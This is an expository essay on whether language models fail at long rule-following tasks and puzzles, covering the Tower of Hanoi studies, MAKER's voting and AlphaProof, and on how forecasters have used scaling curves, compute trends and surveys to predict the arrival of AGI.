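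Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper. They dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs, but defended their main finding. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, well within the output limit, and their first wrong move came early, at about move 40 of 255 with eight discs. Lawsen also accepted that most models failed before reaching the limit. He suggested that they stopped too soon because they misjudged the limit, but that cannot explain a wrong move at move 40.

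A small, constant error rate per move can partly explain why success collapses so suddenly as discs are added. Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves a stack of a given size 90% of the time would succeed 81% of the time with one more disc, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disc. However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten, even though the rule for each move is the same.

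### A long solution is not a large search

The Tower of Hanoi has exponentially long solutions but needs no search, because a simple rule gives the correct next move in every position. A satisfiability problem with 100 variables has a solution only 100 values long, but there are about 10^30 candidates. Lighthill's explosion concerns the number of candidates to search, whereas Apple's best-known result concerns the length of the solution.

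One of Shojaee and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They put the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping. If search had been the obstacle, the algorithm should have helped a great deal.

Models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. The puzzle has few possible states, since six people and a boat can be distributed over two banks in at most 2^7 = 128 ways, and even an exhaustive search would finish at once. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. These results show that the models of early 2025 could not follow exact rules reliably over many steps, but none of them shows a reasoning model failing because of the combinatorial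 explosion.

Blocks World comes closest to a real search problem, since the models were instructed to find the shortest solution, which is NP-hard. But as Lawsen notes, the simulator accepted any valid solution, so the scores do not measure how well the models searched for the shortest one.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025 a system called MAKER completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Each call to the model received only the rule, the current position and the previous move, and returned a single move and the new position, so old errors and irrelevant text could not accumulate in the prompt.

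The system also took a vote on every move. It asked for answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The following figures come from applying this formula to a model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers.

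| Required lead, k | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10^(−456) |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error on a move about 1,000 times less likely. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation grows slightly faster than the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (k = 3), and the system made no errors. The exponential decline in accuracy that LeCun described does not occur here because the process corrects errors before they reach the next step.

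The result depends on conditions that the Tower of Hanoi meets unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew how to divide the task into steps. The right answer also has to be the most common one at every step, and the errors have to be fairly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded very long or badly formatted answers because their errors were more likely to coincide.

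In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a case in which those conditions fail. They repeated the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping tests with newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning settings, again with the strategy in the prompt and no other software. In Checker Jumping, most moves were easy, but each model got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers that probability to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%.

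Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to let the model look ahead when its answers disagreed. The model wrote out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system took a vote on the overlapping predictions. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, whereas single-step calls failed beyond 11. In Apple's experiments, models had struggled with four pieces on each side, which take 24 moves. Comparing these results is not a fair test of the models, because the later system did much of the organising for its model.

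Earlier text could help a model as well as harm it. When GPT-5.2 got the first of several moves right, it usually continued correctly, and on the larger puzzles it did better when it could write several moves in one answer than when it had to write each one separately. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a system that combined several models might avoid many of them.

Better organisation has not eliminated sudden failures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) again found that performance was stable on small puzzles but dropped rapidly beyond a certain size. Models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them. Since even a constant error rate per step would produce such a drop, the steepness of the drop alone is weak evidence of a fundamental limit.

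### Proposing steps and checking them

Theorem proving, Lighthill's own example of combinatorial explosion, requires both a long chain of correct steps and a large search. Unlike most tasks, it also allows every step to be checked automatically. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic, however plausible it looks.

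AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines this checker with AlphaZero's method. A neural network takes the statements still to be proved as input and proposes next steps. The checker rejects the invalid ones, and for each valid step it returns what remains to be proved. A search then follows the most promising branches. The network trains on each proof the system finds, so it gets better at proposing steps that tend to lead to a proof. The early theorem provers instead generated steps by fixed rules, and most of those steps were irrelevant.

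In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the one the fewest contestants solved. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days of computing, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Lean's checker guarantees that a proof matches the formal statement, but not that the translation is accurate.

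Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten possible steps at each point. An unguided search has 10^50 possible sequences to search. With a network that proposes a right step 90% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about once in 194 attempts. The work still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but each further step adds only about 11% instead of multiplying it by ten. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore find proofs about 65 steps longer in the same time, compared with three steps longer without the network.

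The checker helps even more if a proof can be split. A proof of 100 steps would take about 38,000 complete attempts, but two intermediate theorems of 50 steps each would take only about 390 attempts together, because the system can check the first and keep it while working on the second. MAKER divided its task similarly, but its researchers knew the division beforehand. In mathematics, choosing the right intermediate theorems is often the hardest part, and a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not whether it will be useful.

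## What forecasters have made of the curves, 2016–2026

Forecasters who doubt that deep learning will end in another AI winter argue that earlier optimists relied on demonstrations, such as a conversation about toy blocks or the proof of an easy theorem, which didn't show a rate of improvement. For deep learning, researchers have measured how loss changes with resources. These forecasters therefore put deep learning in a different class and consider the past winters weak evidence about its future.

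This argument only removes a reason for pessimism. Anyone forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, must also assume that developers can keep adding resources and that a model with low enough loss will have those abilities.

### The case from the curves

Gwern Branwen made the best-known early case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He had expected further scaling to become hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and he reported that "the scaling curves still are not bending".

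Branwen connected loss with intelligence by arguing that a model first learns the common regularities of text, such as spelling and vocabulary, and that its remaining error lies increasingly in passages that take reasoning to predict. A model that always chooses the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she", though any reader would notice the difference. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought a model that matched it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

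Branwen also projected the loss of a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. He used a formula fitted to the GPT-3 models, 2.57·C^(−0.048) with C in petaflop-days, which gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for the larger model. He compared this fall of 28% with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he said had halved the loss. But he had given GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3), whereas the formula uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the earlier step had cut the loss by only a quarter, slightly less than the projected step would. The formula also has no floor, meaning a level below which loss cannot fall, and 1.24 is far below the floors of 1.69 and 1.82 that researchers later fitted to the Chinchilla experiments. This comparison is rough because those experiments used different text.

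He acknowledged that the weakest part of his argument was the step from loss to abilities. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear, and nobody knew what a further fall in loss would bring.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the argument more simply in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that expecting models to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He counted orders of magnitude of effective compute, which combines physical compute with the savings from better algorithms. Each had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they would add four in four years. He forecast five, which required another factor of ten, for instance from a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion. By his estimates, the step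 from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude, so the trend lines alone would not quite produce another step of that size.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts, points out that the factors multiply, so small errors in the rates make a large difference to the total. If compute and algorithms had each grown by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the combined gain over four years would have been only about 250-fold.

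Aschenbrenner's straight lines show inputs rising over time. He described the resulting abilities by analogy, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, though he called the comparison imperfect. The measurements do not establish whether another step of the same size would produce a model comparable to a researcher. He also warned that developers were running out of internet text, but quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed that this "will not be a blocker".

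A sceptical LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out the enthusiasts' argument, then rejects it. It predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath's hardest problems are strong evidence against that prediction. They are weaker evidence for Branwen's version of the argument, because developers had by then added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought to pretraining.

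### What earlier forecasters had to go on

Muehlhauser (2016) studied the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found less hype about general AI than is commonly assumed. That hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. Forecasters therefore have only one clear earlier case from which to calculate a base rate for how often hopes for general AI fail.

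In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists disagreed about when computers would reach adult human intelligence: 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. One of the most quoted predictions, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The article attributed it to Marvin Minsky, who denied having said it.

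Individual forecasters had a poor record. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another and that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Muehlhauser's sources partly support the claim that earlier booms relied on demonstrations. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that when he joined MIT's AI laboratory as a graduate student in the 1970s, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". In 1982 *Fortune* warned of a "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine. It wrote that people who tried the next step usually found that the combinatorial explosion made it prohibitively expensive.

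The expert systems of the 1980s fit the claim less well. By 1986 one of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Customers had measured benefits, and the boom still ended. They had no curve that related further investment to further benefits.

Some earlier forecasters did extrapolate a measured trend. Muehlhauser reports that a search for individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extended the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. They had a good curve for computer power but no measurement of how much ability it would produce.

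### Counting attempts by years or by compute

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to work out how much past failure to build AGI should count in a forecast, using as little information about AI as possible. He treated each year of research since 1956 as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of producing AGI. The standard rule for such problems, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with a 50% chance for the first trial. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, which is absurd for so ambitious a project.

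Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance by looking at comparable undertakings, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. His central value was 1 in 300 for the first year. His model then reduces to

P = n / (M + N + n)

where P is the chance of success in the next n trials and N is the number of failures so far. M describes the forecaster's initial scepticism: before any trials, she would have given even odds of success within the first M. A starting chance of 1 in 300 makes M equal to 299. There were 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more trials by the end of 2036, so P = 16/379, or 4.2%.

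He then defined a trial as a 1% increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system so far. Counting tenfold increases instead makes the arithmetic easier and hardly changes the result. He estimated that between 1956 and 2020 computing became 10^11 times cheaper and spending on the largest system rose from one dollar to $4.6 million, so compute went through about 17.7 tenfold increases. He expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and considered both a cautious and an aggressive forecast of spending. Setting M to about 26 tenfold increases approximately reproduces his published results.

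| What counts as a trial | M | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| A tenfold increase in compute, largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | 26 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 7% |
| A tenfold increase in compute, largest run costs $100 billion by 2036 | 26 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 13% |

The chance rises because compute has grown much faster than research inputs usually do. Davidson assumed that research effort typically grows by 4.3% a year and, in this example, that doubling it is equivalent to doubling compute five times. At that pace, 26 tenfold increases in compute would take roughly 280 years, but AI had nearly 18 in 64 years. Changing the unit can therefore triple the forecast probability without any new evidence about what AI systems can do.

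Davidson weighted several versions of the model and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%. Without using a loss curve, his model supports one part of the argument from measured returns, that failure so far is weak evidence against success soon unless one had expected AGI to be easy. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 364.

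The model also does not account for how close existing systems are to AGI, which Davidson lists as a weakness. Its cautious compute forecast now looks too low. By the estimates Ord cites, GPT-4.5 used about 700 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of 2.8 orders of magnitude in five years, compared with the 3.3 forecast for sixteen years.

### Setting a target for compute

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's approach in a 2020 draft report on biological anchors. She estimated how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with processes in nature, then asked when developers could afford that much. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, according to figures in Davidson, and the nervous systems of all animals during evolution performed about 10^41. Cotra gave much of the weight to estimates between these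 extremes and reached a median date of around 2050.

The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a range that training compute would cover in 28 years if it grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 operations, which is already past the lower anchor, and GPT-4 was not AGI. The anchors set a target for compute but provide no evidence that a network trained with that much would have a person's abilities. Davidson later used a compute-based model to estimate how quickly AI's capabilities would grow once it could do a substantial share of human work. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

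In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to derive the target from the loss curve, a method they called the direct approach. The loss above the floor, L − E, is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge for distinguishing human text from a model's. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs evidence of log 9, or about 2.2. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need only about nine tokens. If nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably do the scientist's writing and much of the thinking behind it.

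Suppose a human judge needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal one. For a paper of 10,000 tokens to pass, the loss above the floor must then fall to about 50 × 2.2/10,000 = 0.011. Extrapolating the original Chinchilla formula to that loss gives roughly 4 × 10^32 operations. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants gives about 2 × 10^30, or 200 times fewer, although both versions fit existing models almost equally well.

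If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 200 delays the forecast by less than four years. But if compute stopped growing between the two figures, the difference would determine whether the target was ever reached. Barnett and Besiroglu treated their result as an upper limit, because a model might do useful research without writing exactly as people do. The method assumes that the power law continues for many orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, down to a floor that nobody has observed.

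### Generalisations, costs and value

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the argument. He called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and compared them with Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production that had arguably begun to slow. He is right that they are observations, and no accepted theory guarantees that they will continue. But engineers planned around Moore's law for decades, and a year after Marcus's article OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. An empirical curve can be a good guide for the next few orders of magnitude even if it would fail over twenty.

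Marcus also objected that predicting words is not comprehension. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had mixed a little grape juice into cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and was "now dead". He also cited research that found larger models were little better at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Later models, however, improved greatly on tests of reasoning.

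Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, restate the objection in a form that better fits recent progress. They point out that AlphaProof combines a neural network with a symbolic proof checker, and that many language models now call on code interpreters, which execute explicit rules. They argue that these successes support hybrid systems over the claim that "scaling is all you need". The argument from measured returns depends on which ingredient produced the gains, because researchers have tested the pretraining curve over much longer extrapolations than the newer reinforcement learning curves. A forecaster who only wants a date may not care where the gains came from.

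Ord's objection that each improvement is very expensive is compatible with the scaling law. The law could hold perfectly and progress could still stop because nobody can pay for the next step. Developers have paid so far, but a forecast of further progress depends on future budgets at least as much as on the law.

Nobody has a comparable curve for economic value. In his account of the last bits, Branwen explains how a small fall in loss could be worth a great deal, but not how much it could be worth or in which jobs.

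### Five tests

The comparison between periods becomes clearer when the single question of whether a curve existed gives way to five.

| Test | Search programs of the 1960s | Computer chess | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone measure a curve? | No, apart from scattered running times | Yes, from 1978 | Yes, from 2017 |
| Did it predict results in advance? | No | Roughly, though the simplest rule overestimated Deep Blue | Yes for loss, less reliably for abilities |
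| How many tasks did it cover? | None | One | Text on almost any subject |
| Did it measure what people wanted? | No | Yes, winning games | Only indirectly |
| Could the inputs keep growing? | Yes, but a thousandfold increase extended a ten-way search by only three steps | Yes, for long enough to beat the champion | Yes so far, about fourfold a year |

Computer chess passes most of the same tests, so pretraining differs from it mainly in breadth.

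Researchers often measure the returns to computing outside AI too. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power improves three-day weather forecasts by about a third of a degree and raises BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points. Over the same period, however, drilling became harder by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Such curves help a weather service or an oil company plan its spending, but nobody infers from them that weather models will learn to do other work.

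### Money, power and chips

The inputs to pretraining have grown mostly because developers spend more. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute for leading models had grown nearly five times as fast as Moore's law alone would allow. According to Tom's Hardware, after the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Much of this spending pays for data centres that also serve customers, so the total is only a loose guide to the compute available for training.

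Spending cannot grow at 77% a year for long. Another five years at that rate would bring it to about $12.6 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's current economic output. Thompson and colleagues warn that if chips stop getting cheaper, the cost of further improvement will rise as fast as the computing power it requires.

Electricity sets another limit. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A site with a hundred times the power would draw the equivalent of about a fifth of average US electricity consumption. More efficient chips would reduce that demand, and developers can spread a training run over several sites, but neither removes the need for new power stations and transmission lines.

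Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. It projected that power would be the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. GPT-4.5 took roughly 2 × 10^26 operations on the estimates above, so fourfold annual growth from early 2025 would reach 2 × 10^29 in 2030. That thousandfold increase would cut the loss above the floor to about a third with either set of Chinchilla constants. After that, compute could grow only as fast as power, chip production and budgets allowed.

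### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on the trend in models' time horizons, as measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or about two and a half years at that rate and four years at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the starting point is also uncertain.

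This is a trend over time, like Epoch AI's index, not a scaling law. Extending it assumes that the combined growth of compute, algorithms and training methods continues, or that AI systems speed up research enough to make up for any shortfall. The trend could continue even if the pretraining curve stops holding, because another source of improvement could take over. Ord disputes the assumption that growth in these inputs will continue, and expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

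The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FRI counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

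FRI collects judgments without imposing a common model, so its medians don't reflect a single view of the curves. A forecaster could choose 2050 because she expects the loss curve to bend, funding and electricity to run short, or the last few occupations to take decades longer to automate than most. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

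Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of general AI. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The dates are four years apart, although much the same community made both forecasts and had the same scaling curves to look at.
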